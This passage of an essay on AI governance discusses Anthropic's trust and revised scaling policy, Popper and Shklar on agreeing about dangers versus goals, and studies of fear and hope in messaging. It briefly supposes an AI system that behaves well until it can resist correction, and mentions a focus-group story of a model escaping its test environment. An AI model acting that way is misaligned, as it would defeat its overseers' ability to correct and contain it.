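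What countries had to give up seems to explain these results better than great-power hostility alone, since the United States and the Soviet Union were rivals in both 1946 and 1967. The Baruch Plan would have required the United States eventually to surrender a weapon only it had, and the Soviet Union to abandon a bomb project already under way. When they signed the Outer Space Treaty in 1967, neither country owned any of the Moon or could be sure of reaching it first. At Bretton Woods, the United States was willing to pay for much of the system, other countries badly needed its money, and any member could leave.

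Three famous cases cannot establish a rule, especially since people tend to forget designs that nobody adopted. Still, they suggest that "early" should mean before anyone has much to lose, which can be long before the danger peaks. A treaty to limit the most capable AI now looks more like the atomic case, because companies and governments would have to give up something they are already building. Rules for settling other star systems are closer to the 1967 treaty.

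### Anthropic's trust and its promise to pause

In 2023, Anthropic set up two arrangements meant to withstand later commercial pressure. It gave an independent body power over its board, and it promised to stop training more powerful models if safety measures fell behind. The board arrangement has survived the company's sale of shares to the public, but the promise is no longer in force.

The independent body is the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October ahead of its public share sale, describes the trustees as financially disinterested. The trust holds a special class of stock that generally allows it to elect and remove a majority of the directors. This stock carries no right to profits and no vote on other matters put to shareholders. On those matters, and in elections for the remaining directors, a company owned by the seven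 founders has 50.1 per cent of the vote.

The trust elects four of the seven directors, according to Nicholas Zinner (2026) in *Anthropic After the IPO*. The trustees choose their own successors and serve one-year terms, which they can renew without limit. The trust's share never expires, whereas the founders' share lapses if fewer than three of them remain at the company for 90 days, according to Nick Lichtenberg (2026) in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*. The trust could therefore outlast the people who created it.

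The trust's power is indirect, however. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that the filing denies the trustees any authority over daily management or strategy, so they have to rely on the directors they choose. Vacancies can also weaken the trustees. According to the post *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), one of the trust's four board seats was empty in early October, which left three directors on each side, and the chief executive could break a tie.

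The trust can also be overridden. In June, Fortune (2026) described a "kill switch" that a supermajority of investors could use against it. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) reads the October filing as allowing the founders to overrule the trust if the employees support them. Some override is defensible, since trustees who choose their own successors could make serious mistakes and nobody else could remove them. But founders and employees own a lot of stock, so they may want to use the override just when safety becomes expensive.

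Mowshowitz also thinks the trust looks like a body for good corporate governance rather than AI safety. Its four current trustees are the head of a global health charity, the head of a national security think tank, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve and a physicist. But their job is to choose capable directors, who can get technical advice.

Legal power may not be enough. OpenAI's board had the authority to dismiss its chief executive, Sam Altman, and did so on 17 November 2023. He returned four days later, after employees revolted and investors applied heavy pressure, and most of the directors who had voted to remove him left. Chris Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public*, treats this as a reason to ask who could refuse in practice when Anthropic's mission conflicts with its profits.

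Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, tied safety requirements to what a model could do instead of to dates. If a model became capable enough to help people make biological weapons, for example, Anthropic would have to introduce stricter safeguards. According to the original text, which PC Gamer quotes, this system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if the company could not keep up with the necessary safety procedures. Version 3.0, released on 24 February 2026, dropped the commitment to pause.

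In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) gave three main reasons:

- **The triggers were ambiguous.** Models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer show that the risk was low. But the tests did not show that it was high either. A long laboratory study gave unclear results, and such studies took so long that more powerful models were available by the time they ended.
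- **Governments had not acted.** Anthropic had hoped that clear evidence of danger would persuade them to impose safeguards on every company. Instead, they had begun to give priority to growth and competition.
- **One company could not meet the highest standards.** RAND judged that protection against the most capable state hackers was not currently possible and would probably require help from national security agencies.

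According to Semafor, an executive also told *Time* that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". The race model of Armstrong and colleagues would predict something close to this for a developer with a small lead.

The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do on its own from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The company will publish nonbinding safety goals and grade its own progress towards them. It will also publish a risk report every three to six months, which outside experts will review in some circumstances. Anthropic had released three more versions of the policy by the end of May.

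Many outsiders thought Anthropic had simply broken its word. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that some of them now consider AI companies' safety commitments worthless, and asks why any other company should make a promise that Anthropic could not keep. The objection has force, because competition was a foreseeable pressure. Semafor quotes a board member who did not want the company to keep "tying [ourselves] to the mast", an allusion to Odysseus. But Odysseus had himself tied to the mast because he knew that he would want to steer towards the Sirens and would ask his crew to untie him.

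Anthropic can answer that a pause by one careful company might only let careless ones take the lead. If so, the promise to pause was a mistake from the start, and keeping it would have made the world less safe. Critics can reply that the company gained trust from the promise for more than two years, then changed it before bearing the full burden of keeping it.

The history of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy gives some support to early design. Anthropic defined the safeguards for its third safety level in detail and put them into effect in May 2025 at a cost it considered reasonable. It left the higher levels largely undefined, hoping to fill them in later, and came to regard them as unworkable. The level of detail may not explain the difference, since the third level was also much cheaper.

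It probably mattered more who could change each arrangement. The company that made the promise could rewrite it, while the trustees have legal rights of their own. Part of the scaling policy now has outside enforcement too. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* describes frameworks like Anthropic's as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union. Anthropic cannot repeal those laws when its competitors move ahead, but the duty that carried over into law is to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, which is much less demanding than a duty to pause.

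## Whether people agree more easily on dangers than on goals

Legislators could agree on a duty to publish safety plans partly because AI companies can meet it so easily. People who take the diagnostic approach hope that a common danger can get people to agree to much stronger measures. People who want very different futures can still agree that they don't want to die or live under a permanent dictatorship. If people agree more easily on dangers than on goals, arguing about a good future could even get in the way of preventing a catastrophe.

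### Popper on rival ideals

The classic argument for starting with dangers comes from Popper's *Utopia and Violence*, a 1947 lecture in Brussels. He began with an argument he found both attractive and dangerous: an action is rational if it serves its purpose, so to act rationally, a government must first decide what kind of society it wants and then plan how to get there.

Popper argued that science cannot settle which society is best. An engineer can use physics to work out how to build a plough or an atomic bomb, but not to decide whether anyone should. People with rival ideals therefore resemble believers in rival religions. When argument fails, supporters of one ideal have to either give up or crush their rivals.

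The length of the project makes this worse, because people's ideas about the best society will probably change during the decades it takes to build one. If the planners change direction each time, they may make no progress and waste the sacrifices people have made. To keep the goal fixed, they have to suppress criticism. Popper concluded that even well-meaning utopians tend to create tyrannies.

Popper thought people could agree on evils much more easily than on ideals. Poverty, war and disease already make people miserable, and the victims can describe their suffering to everyone else. People know ideals only from their own dreams and those of "our poets and prophets". Popper therefore wanted governments to fight specific evils directly, for example by guaranteeing a minimum income or building hospitals, and to leave the pursuit of happiness to individuals. He did not reject every ideal,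 and he thought an international court and police force could work.

This argument applies much better to the harms AI already causes than to the catastrophes that worry people who take the diagnostic approach. Nobody has experienced human extinction or a dictatorship that AI made permanent, so there are no victims to ask. People know about these catastrophes from models, scenarios and novels, which is also how they know about utopias. Almost everyone agrees that extinction would be terrible, but they disagree about whether AI could cause it.

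### Shklar's liberalism of fear

The political theorist Judith Shklar (1928–1992), who had escaped from the Nazis, built a version of liberalism that starts from the greatest evil instead of the highest good. Kaufmann's *Fear, liberalism of in Judith Shklar* explains that she identified this evil as "cruelty and the fear it inspires, and the very fear of fear itself". She argued that every political system gives some people more power than others, which they may abuse, so everyone needs a state that has to obey the law. An essay on the history website Bunk argues that this idea is especially relevant when people have conflicting values that nobody can reconcile.

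People may broadly agree about right and wrong, but Shklar wrote in Dissent that they "differ enormously" in how they rank virtues and vices. Someone who thinks the worst sin is pride, because it rejects God, will not put cruelty first. People also rank the dangers of AI differently, so two people who fear both extinction and permanent tyranny could still disagree about the world government in MacAskill and Assadi's example.

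The political philosopher Michael Walzer made a more basic objection in *On Negative Politics*. He compares the liberalism of fear to a city's defences and asks what the defenders are protecting. If they only want to stay alive, their safest choice may be to surrender. People who fight usually want to protect much more, such as their families, religions and plans for the future. Walzer also recalls the economists who expected entrepreneurs to appear in Eastern Europe as soon as governments stopped restricting business. Few appeared, because people learn the habits of enterprise from their culture. In the same way, keeping tyrants out does not create a free society, so he thinks the liberalism of fear depends on a "liberalism of hope".

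But people with different hopes can still defend the same city. Walzer himself thinks people should usually help defend even societies they dislike against violent tyrants. Shklar hoped the United States would guarantee everyone the chance to earn a living wage, partly because slavery had made paid work a sign of equal citizenship there, but she did not claim that people everywhere had this right. Rules for the whole world can therefore be based on fear while each country pursues its own hopes.

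Some critics have called Shklar's liberalism complacent and conservative. Hall, in *Complacent and Conservative?*, argues that they have misread her. Invernizzi (2026), in *Putting Public Cruelty First*, uses her ideas to diagnose present-day injustices.

### A common danger and a common prize

Rival states have often cooperated without agreeing on what a good society is. The United States and the Soviet Union limited their missile defences in 1972 while disagreeing about capitalism. In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control of any decision to use nuclear weapons, and neither had to accept the other's political system to do so.

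Such countries would find it much harder to agree on a full picture of the future. *A Roadmap for Governing AI* compares their rules and finds that European and American policy aims to protect individual rights, while Chinese rules require generative AI to reflect "socialist core values". It finds that they share an interest in political stability and in preventing ethnic hatred and discrimination, "at least in the letter of the law". Even this agreement may be superficial, since one government may associate stability with fair elections and another with having no opposition.

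Dafoe is more hopeful about shared goals, and thinks an appealing vision could help to lead countries out of a race. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) gives some support to both sides. It identifies five conditions that make AI companies more likely to cooperate on safety:

- they trust one another;
- they all gain a lot if everyone cooperates;
- a company loses little if it cooperates and others don't;
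- a company gains little by taking advantage of others' cooperation;
- they all lose a lot if nobody cooperates.

A larger shared prize and a worse shared disaster both help, but in different ways. In the invented example below, two developers each choose to be careful or to rush. Each number is how much one developer values that result.

| Situation | If the other is careful | If the other rushes | Best choice |
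|---|---|---|---|
| **Starting point** | Careful 3, rush 4 | Careful 0, rush 1 | Always rush |
| **Larger common prize** | Careful 5, rush 4 | Careful 0, rush 1 | Do the same as the other |
| **Worse common disaster** | Careful 3, rush 4 | Careful 0, rush −3 | Do the opposite of the other |
| **Both changes** | Careful 5, rush 4 | Careful 0, rush −3 | Always be careful |

With the larger prize, a developer should be careful if it thinks there is more than a 50 per cent chance that its rival will be careful too, so mutual trust is enough for both to be careful. With the worse disaster, a developer should be careful only if it thinks that chance is below 75 per cent. Above that, it gains by rushing, so each developer has a reason to appear reckless to make the other hold back. Only the two changes together make being careful the best choice whatever the rival does.

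Agreeing about a danger could be enough to make two developers careful if either could cause the disaster alone by rushing, because rushing would then be less attractive even when the other was careful. But if the disaster happens only when both rush, they can agree about the danger and still compete over which of them has to be careful.

### Room for many utopias

Even if a shared vision would help rivals cooperate, its supporters might force it on everyone else, as Popper feared. The philosopher Robert Nozick illustrated the problem in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) by listing Moses, Picasso, Elizabeth Taylor, Henry Ford and many others, and asking whether one kind of life could be best for all of them.

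Nozick's solution was a framework in which people form communities with their own rules and anyone may leave. One community could abolish private property while its neighbour left everything to the market. People could try to persuade others to join, but could not force them.

Gillis draws on Nozick to defend AI ideal governance against the charge that it suppresses pluralism. People can design an institution, such as an AI company committed to safety, without telling anyone how to live. They can also make individual freedom the goal, and revise their plans when they think of something better. Gillis cites the writer Holden Karnofsky's poll on which of several utopias people would most like to live in. One that resembled Nozick's did much better than less liberal alternatives. The description of that utopia included happiness, wealth and strong friendships for everyone, so the poll shows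 little about whether people would accept freedom if it made some of them miserable.

This is a good answer to Popper, who ended his lecture by demanding that everyone be free to arrange their life, as long as others had the same right. That is also a vision of a good society, close to Nozick's.

However, communities cannot make every decision separately. If one builds superintelligence, all the others have to live with the consequences, including those that wanted nothing to do with AI. Nozick's framework can let people choose different ways of life, but they still need to decide together about technologies that affect everybody.

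### What people have signed

Public statements offer some evidence about what people can agree on. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The statement identified a danger without proposing a remedy. Its signatories included the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

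In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement proposing a remedy. Its signatories called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific consensus that this could be done safely and controllably, and strong public support for it. Hinton and Bengio signed this statement too, but the heads of the three companies did not. By then these companies had invested much more in the technology, which may also explain why their heads did not sign.

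More than 100,000 people signed the 2025 statement, including Steve Bannon, Donald Trump's former chief strategist, and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's former national security adviser. The statement's introduction listed dangers ranging from economic obsolescence and lost freedoms to extinction, so Bannon and Rice could agree on a measure even if they feared different things.

The signatories also left open questions such as who would enforce the prohibition and what would happen to a country that ignored it. Amodei and the AI Futures Project see many of the same dangers but disagree about whether an agreement between the United States and China could work.

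Positive declarations can attract broad support too. In 2021 all 193 member states of UNESCO, the UN's cultural and scientific agency, adopted a recommendation on the ethics of AI. It commits them to human dignity, a flourishing environment, diversity, and peaceful and just societies. The United States was not a member at the time, but China and Russia were. The recommendation also opposes using AI for mass surveillance, but it is not legally binding, and China still runs one of the world's largest surveillance systems.

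Declarations about danger can commit their signatories to just as little. At Bletchley Park in 2023, 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union recognised that advanced AI could cause catastrophic harm, but accepted no binding limits. A summit in Paris in February 2025 produced a more positive statement on inclusive and sustainable AI. About 60 countries signed, including China, but the United States and Britain refused. The American government had changed between the two summits, so the comparison may not show that dangers are easier to agree on than goals.

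Environmental treaties show more clearly what happens when somebody proposes a remedy. Nearly every country joined the 1992 convention against dangerous climate change. In 1997 the Kyoto Protocol set binding limits on rich countries' emissions, and the United States never ratified it. But the Montreal Protocol of 1987 set limits on chemicals that damage the ozone layer, and every country eventually joined. Industry could replace most of those chemicals fairly cheaply, and poorer countries received extra time and money.

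People who agree on a danger can still agree after someone proposes a specific remedy, if the remedy is affordable and those who lose most from it receive help. The companies and countries that expect to build superintelligence first would lose an enormous amount if it were prohibited. They would probably need something valuable in return, and deciding what to offer them is constructive work.

### What the public wants

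Ordinary people may agree more than companies and governments do. In a Gallup survey of Americans in spring 2025, 80 per cent wanted rules on AI safety and data security even if AI then developed more slowly. That autumn, a Future of Life Institute survey of 2,000 American adults found that 64 per cent wanted superhuman AI developed only once it was proven safe and controllable, or never, while only 5 per cent supported fast development without regulation. The institute campaigns for restrictions, but Gallup also found broad support for regulation.

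Neither survey shows how much people would give up for safety. Most respondents would not notice slower AI development in their daily lives. They might answer differently if slowing down meant waiting longer for a cure for a disease they had, or if they thought China would carry on alone.

People also agree about some of the benefits they want from AI. In a Pew Research Center survey of about 5,000 American adults in June 2025, half were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI, and only 10 per cent were more excited than concerned. Yet 74 per cent thought AI should have a role in forecasting the weather, and 66 per cent in developing medicines. A similar share, 73 per cent, opposed any role for AI in advising people about their faith.

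These questions differ too much to show whether people agree more on dangers or on goals. Supporting AI in medicine is also much easier than choosing a future for all of society. Still, the results don't suggest that people can agree only on dangers.

### Who defines the danger or the goal

Agreement on a danger can also depend on who chose it. *The Stories We Govern By* examines one manifesto from each of the three groups it compares:

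- **People worried about existential risk.** *The Problem*, by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), warns that superintelligence could wipe out humanity, and calls for an international "off switch".
- **Accelerationists.** *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, by the investor Marc Andreessen, treats stagnation and excessive regulation as the danger, and trusts entrepreneurs and markets to make everyone better off.
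- **Critical AI scholars.** The research philosophy of the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR) warns that AI could strengthen existing inequalities. DAIR wants marginalised communities to help decide what researchers build, and to be able to refuse harmful systems.

The study compares how each text describes a good future, the present social order, the role of science and technology, and people's power to change course. The groups disagree about dangers as much as goals, because each group mostly fears the failure of what it hopes for. This counts against Popper's claim, at least among committed activists. But the study covers only one text per group, and people who write manifestos have little reason to stress what they share with their opponents.

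*The Stories We Govern By* concludes that all three texts are deterministic because they present the future as largely fixed unless people adopt the authors' remedies. This criticism seems to fit Andreessen's faith in markets better than the two warnings. Someone who says a bridge will collapse unless engineers repair it thinks people can affect the outcome. The criticism is more convincing when applied to the range of remedies, since each text leaves little room for the others' solutions.

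The study recommends "pragmatic governance" instead. Officials would keep public records of the harms and benefits AI causes, provide redress for victims, test policies in small trials and revise them with help from the public. Nuclear regulators partly work this way. They have changed their rules after accidents such as Three Mile Island and Fukushima, but they also model accidents that have not happened.

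People who work on catastrophic risk reply that some AI failures might leave no second chance, a strong objection that the study acknowledges but does not resolve. Regulators can also learn about major failures from minor ones only if the two have similar causes. If an AI system behaved well until it was powerful enough to resist correction, its record would look excellent until the disaster.

Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025), in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, criticise the appeal to agreed dangers more directly. They work with AlgorithmWatch, which investigates how automated systems affect people's rights. They argue that concentrating on extinction creates an "illusion of neutrality". It seems impartial because nearly everyone opposes extinction, but it draws attention away from questions that democracies have to argue about, such as how to hold companies accountable.

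Loi and colleagues blame expected-value calculations for much of this. If an action has even a 1 per cent chance of affecting countless future people, the calculation can make any harm to people alive today look trivial. Dignity and justice are hard to include in such calculations at all. Loi and colleagues also suspect that these methods favour dangers with short, simple causes. Human rights violations could weaken democracy, which could prevent countries from cooperating and leave them unable to deal with an existential threat. They think longtermists pay far less attention to this indirect route than to misaligned AI.

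Part of this criticism is mistaken. People can take extinction seriously without counting future generations, since a 1 per cent chance of killing everyone alive means about 80 million deaths on average. People who care mainly about rights can also object to companies imposing that risk without consent. Nor does every long-term concern suit the industry, as Loi and colleagues suggest, because a prohibition on superintelligence would seriously damage AI companies' plans.

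But Loi and colleagues are right that agreeing extinction would be bad does not settle how much money or attention should go to preventing it. They accept that long-term risks matter, and want to combine safeguards against them with work on present harms. For example, AlgorithmWatch found that chatbots' safeguards against election misinformation did not reliably recognise regional candidates in Germany. A global list of catastrophic risks would probably omit this problem, even though it could affect who governs a region.

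In *A Roadmap for Governing AI*, first published through the Harvard Kennedy School in January 2024, Danielle Allen and her colleagues take a constructive approach and criticise current risk-based regulation as "reactive" and "punitive". The European Union's AI Act, for example, sorts uses of AI by risk. This method draws heavily on rules for medical and behavioural research, which have traditionally focused on harm to individuals.

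Such rules can miss some harms, as the paper's example of bail shows. An algorithm trained on biased data may unfairly recommend keeping a defendant in jail, and a regulator can look for that. But if judges gradually hand over their decisions to algorithms, people may stop regarding the courts as legitimate, a harm that no single defendant could point to. Allen and her colleagues want governments to ask whether technology advances human flourishing, and to invest in public goods as well as restrict harmful uses.

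*The Stories We Govern By* criticises the same law for almost the opposite reason, that it relies too much on identifying risks in advance. Both criticisms could be fair, because lawmakers can react to known harms and then write those harms into categories that fit later systems badly.

Somebody also has to define flourishing, so the critics' question about who chooses the danger applies equally to their own goals. Allen and her colleagues argue that flourishing requires individual autonomy, which in turn requires democratic governance and economic empowerment. They acknowledge that the democratic requirement is a problem for countries that are not democracies. Even in a democracy, someone who values obedience to a religious tradition more than autonomy could object.

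Allen and her colleagues offer a practical way for people with different priorities to work together. They regard the conflict between present harms and future catastrophes as a problem of organisation rather than philosophy. Existing agencies could deal with present harms, while a new agency or task force monitored emerging capabilities. This work could begin before people agreed on which danger was worse. But legislators would still have to decide which dangers deserved more when they divided money and legal powers between the agencies.

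## Whether hope or fear leads people to act

Legislators are more likely to find money to address these dangers if voters press them to, but most voters do not yet rank AI among their main concerns. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) describes a survey of about 10,000 people in the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland, who ranked AI as a less important problem than war, climate change, unemployment or mental health. Most people favour regulating AI when a pollster asks, but when the public cares little about an issue, officials and lobbyists mostly decide what happens.

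### Two claims about motivation

People who rely on warnings think fear creates urgency. The climate activist Greta Thunberg told the World Economic Forum in 2019 that she wanted leaders to panic rather than hope. On this view, a pleasant vision makes people complacent because they can enjoy imagining a good future and leave the work to others.

Advocates of positive visions think that constant warnings paralyse people and that visions of better futures inspire them. In *Envision paradise in the face of catastrophe*, Wehner (2025) describes at first dismissing essays about better futures as a distraction from superintelligence, but now recommends imagining such futures, partly because thinking about doom all day is depressing and a positive goal may protect people from burnout. This advice is for people who already work on the problem, and their needs may be quite different from those of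 people who have never thought about it.

Visions might also discourage people, an objection to AI ideal governance that Gillis considers. A description of a perfect institution may only show readers how far away it is and leave them lamenting the present, or it may seem so strange that they stop listening. A warning about extinction might motivate them more, since it appeals to self-interest and requires less agreement about values.

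Gillis replies that some ideal theories do explain how to reach the ideal, and that somebody else can work out the policy programme for the others. Gillis has no real defence against the charge of strangeness, and concedes that weird theories may well be ineffective. A commenter on the essay thought this conceded a great deal, since any accurate picture of life after advanced AI will probably seem as odd to us as a secular democracy full of glowing machines would have seemed to medieval Europeans.

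Gillis thinks that whether warnings motivate people more depends on the person, and mentions the role of utopian ideas in Silicon Valley, where Elon Musk gave SpaceX craft names from science fiction. The example shows that such ideas motivate some people, but not how many, or whether they would motivate a finance minister.

### Fear in health campaigns

Most experiments on fear concern health. A *fear appeal* is a message that emphasises the harm people will suffer unless they follow its advice. *Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015) combined 248 samples from experiments on fear appeals, totalling 27,372 participants. Each experiment compared people who saw a frightening message with people who saw a milder one or none.

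On average, fear moved attitudes, intentions and behaviour towards the advice by *d* = 0.29. This measure is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, which describes how much individuals vary. If the results follow a bell curve, an effect of 0.29 puts the average person in the frightened group ahead of about 61 per cent of the comparison group. Some conditions changed the effect:

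| Condition | Effect (*d*) | Samples |
|---|---|---|
| **The message assures people that they can follow the advice, or that it works** | 0.43 | 92 |
| **The message gives no such assurance** | 0.21 | 154 |
| **People have to act once, for example by getting a vaccination** | 0.43 | 82 |
| **People have to act repeatedly, for example by exercising** | 0.21 | 166 |
| **The participants are university students** | 0.34 | 145 |
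| **The participants come from the general population** | 0.14 | 45 |

Tannenbaum and colleagues found no condition in which fear reliably backfired, which counts against the claim that warnings paralyse people. But in the 21 samples that allowed the comparison, very frightening messages did no better than moderately frightening ones. The effect was larger among students than in the general population. This difference could be due to chance, but it is a reason not to expect the larger effect outside a university.

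Other researchers are much more sceptical. *Fear appeals to promote better health behaviors* describes a decades-long dispute in which critics argue that fear triggers defensive reactions and works only in very rare cases. Evidence about behaviour can also be scarce. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns* reviewed 54 articles and found that fear generally improved attitudes and intentions. Only one of the studies recorded whether people got vaccinated, and in that study the fear appeal made no difference.

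### Gains and losses

Campaigners can also give the same advice by describing what is gained by following it ("Wear a mask and save lives") or what is lost by ignoring it ("If you don't wear a mask, people may die"). *Health Message Framing Effects on Attitudes, Intentions, and Behavior* (Gallagher and Updegraff, 2012) combined 94 studies that compared the two kinds of message. Messages about gains were slightly better at getting people to prevent illness, for instance by giving up smoking, with a correlation of 0.075 after a later correction. If half of all participants followed the advice, that correlation would mean about 54 per cent of those who read about gains did so, compared with 46 per cent of those who read about losses.

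They found no difference in attitudes or intentions, or in behaviour meant to detect illness, such as cancer screening. The advantage of messages about gains for prevention may not hold for every habit. *The effects of gain-loss framed message on physical activity attitudes* combined eight experiments, with 1,110 people in total, that measured whether people exercised more. Messages about gains did better than messages about losses by 0.15 standard deviations, but the margin of error included no difference.

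*In COVID-19 health messaging, loss framing increases anxiety* (Dorison, Coles and colleagues, 2022) reports an experiment in which 15,929 people in 84 countries were randomly shown advice about masks and isolation framed as either gains or losses. Loss framing made people more anxious, but did not improve their intentions to follow the advice, their support for public health policies or their interest in learning more. Intentions had little room to improve, since they already averaged 6.47 on a seven-point scale. Support for policies, the result most relevant to governance, did have room to improve.

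The 2012 findings are weak evidence that hope is better than fear at leading people to act, though they are sometimes cited for that claim. Both kinds of message recommend the same behaviour, and a sentence about healthy lungs is very different from a vision of a better society.

### Imagining a better society

In *Functions of Utopia* (2018), Julian Fernando and colleagues found that people who thought more about ideal societies were also more inclined to criticise their own and try to change it. Since this might have been because discontented people daydream more, a second study prompted some participants to imagine an ideal society. These participants reported stronger intentions to criticise and change the real one. A third study suggested that the effect came from comparing the ideal with the present. These findings concern intentions, which people often don't act on.

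The kind of utopia also seems to matter. In *Greens or Space Invaders* (2020), Fernando and colleagues found that a society living in harmony with nature motivated people more than a high-tech, science-fiction one, which many hopeful descriptions of advanced AI resemble.

Gabriele Oettingen and colleagues have found that daydreams can reduce effort. In a 1991 study with Thomas Wadden, Oettingen followed 25 obese women through a weight-loss programme. Women who *expected* to succeed lost more weight than those who didn't, but women with the most positive *fantasies* about being slim lost about 11 kilograms less than those with the most negative ones. The study was very small and did not assign the fantasies at random, but later experiments did. In one set, by Heather Kappes, Eesha Sharma and Oettingen (2013), people who had imagined the happy end of a crisis were less willing to donate when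 a charity asked for a lot of money or time. Their willingness to meet small requests did not change, but AI governance mostly needs the larger kind of effort.

Oettingen's remedy is *mental contrasting*, in which people imagine getting what they want and then imagine the main obstacle in their way. Wang, Wang and Gai (2021) pooled 21 studies of this technique combined with "if this happens, I will do that" plans, and found that the combination improved how well people reached their goals by about 0.34 standard deviations. But contrasting strengthens commitment mainly when people expect to succeed, and it tends to make them give up when they don't.

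This helps settle the argument about ideal theories. Seeing the gap between the present and the ideal can motivate or discourage people, depending on whether they believe they can close it. A vision without a theory of transition is therefore likely to motivate people poorly, as well as being hard to carry out.

However, contrasting good and bad futures does not always help. *AI-Generated Letters from the Future* (2026) tested personalised letters about climate change, written by an AI system as if from the future, on 1,654 American parents. The letters made parents feel more concern for others but had no detectable effect on their donations or support for climate policies. The researchers cautiously suggest that describing good and bad outcomes in the same letter made the good one less believable.

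### Messages about AI

Talking about extinction can change what people believe. At a book event at Harvard in March 2026, 89 people estimated the risk from AI before and after the event. Their median estimate rose from 50 to 70 per cent, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). They had chosen to attend, and there was no comparison group.

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three experiments, with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, that tested the common complaint that talk of extinction diverts attention from bias, misinformation and lost jobs. Participants read five headlines about either AI's existential risks, its immediate harms or its benefits, while a control group read none. The existential headlines raised ratings of AI's ability to cause a catastrophe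 by 0.25 to 0.28 points on a five-point scale. They did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms, which participants considered more likely throughout.

This is good news for people who want to warn about both, but it doesn't fully answer the complaint, because a legislator with a fixed budget has to choose between dangers even if a survey respondent can rate them all highly. Hoes and Gilardi also asked about a petition and AI policies in some of the surveys, but their article focuses on beliefs about risk.

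Trippenbach and colleagues showed 1,063 Americans sets of four messages, drawn from 18 on six themes, and asked which was the most compelling and which the least. Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children, while those about existential risk came last overall. Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that this is because reminders of death make people defensive. Tannenbaum and colleagues tested several predictions of that theory on health messages and found no support for them, so it may matter more that people can picture losing a job but not a takeover by machines.

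All six themes were dangers, so the experiment compared one fear with another. It measured which messages people preferred, and those about jobs did best. Participants in its focus groups cared deeply about jobs but seldom connected them with political action, because they thought it was up to them to retrain. Even if a campaign about jobs succeeded, its supporters might demand protection for workers and show little interest in testing models for dangerous abilities.

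Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) recommends combining the themes. In focus groups that July and August, conservatives and liberals both responded well to a story that began with present harms, moved to an AI model that had escaped its test environment, and ended with future catastrophes. Focus groups can identify a promising message but can't show how much it would change a population's behaviour.

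The closest test of hope against fear comes from a master's dissertation at the University of Oxford. It randomly assigned 1,200 Americans to read an alarming article about catastrophic AI risk, a hopeful one, a mixture of the two, or nothing. The results depended on what the researcher measured:

- **Belief in the risk** rose most after the alarming article. The share of people who rated the existential risk "extremely high" was 9 per cent, compared with 2 per cent in the control group.
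- **Support for a federal regulator** rose after all three articles, with no significant difference between them.
- **Support for a six-month pause** rose most after the alarming article.
- **Plans to read or talk about the risks** rose slightly after both the hopeful and the alarming article.

The hopeful article described promising efforts to reduce the risks, so the study tested hope of escaping a disaster. A vision of life after AI might have had a different effect. The researcher warned that the study was highly imperfect. It used only one article of each kind, and a better-written article could have changed the result. Still, the hopeful article seemed to work partly by persuading readers that regulation would be effective, much like the assurances that strengthened fear appeals about health.

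Most American voters already seem worried about AI. In a survey for the Institute for Family Studies' *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence*, 36 per cent of voters called AI a big threat, 35 per cent called it concerning, and only 8 per cent found it exciting. For people who are already worried, a feasible remedy may do more to prompt action than another warning.

### From patients to officials

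Findings about health transfer poorly to international policy. A smoker who quits reduces their own risk, but a citizen who signs a petition barely changes the chance of a catastrophe, and a minister cannot make another country keep its promises. Fear appeals worked roughly twice as well when they assured people that they could reduce the risk, which is hard to say honestly about international policy. They also worked about half as well when people had to act repeatedly, and a treaty needs inspections for decades.

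Climate change is a closer comparison, since nobody can solve it alone. *A registered report megastudy on the persuasiveness of the most-cited climate messages* tested ten well-known kinds of message on 13,544 Americans. Six of them changed several attitudes, by 1 to 4 percentage points, but none increased donations to environmental causes.

Officials also have advisers, careers and parties to consider, and researchers know less about how they respond. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025) notes that surveys of political elites are rarer than surveys of the public or of AI experts. Researchers have mostly asked the experts about danger. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) randomly gave each expert in its study one of four texts. Three were warnings about technology, the fourth was a news article that avoided existential risk,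 and none described a good future.

Individual cases are hard to interpret. Ronald Reagan watched *The Day After*, a film about nuclear war, in October 1983 and wrote in his diary that it had left him "greatly depressed". Four years later he signed a treaty with the Soviet Union that eliminated a class of missiles. But Reagan also hoped for a world without nuclear weapons, so either fear or hope could have led him to sign, and the treaty had many other causes.

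A message's effect on its audience doesn't show whether the research behind it is good. Fear of a German atomic bomb moved the American government to act, and the result was an arms race. A dull threat model can be correct and useful if one engineer reads it and closes a security hole. Extinction came last in Trippenbach and colleagues' test, which is a reason to campaign differently but isn't evidence that extinction is less likely.

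### The missing experiment

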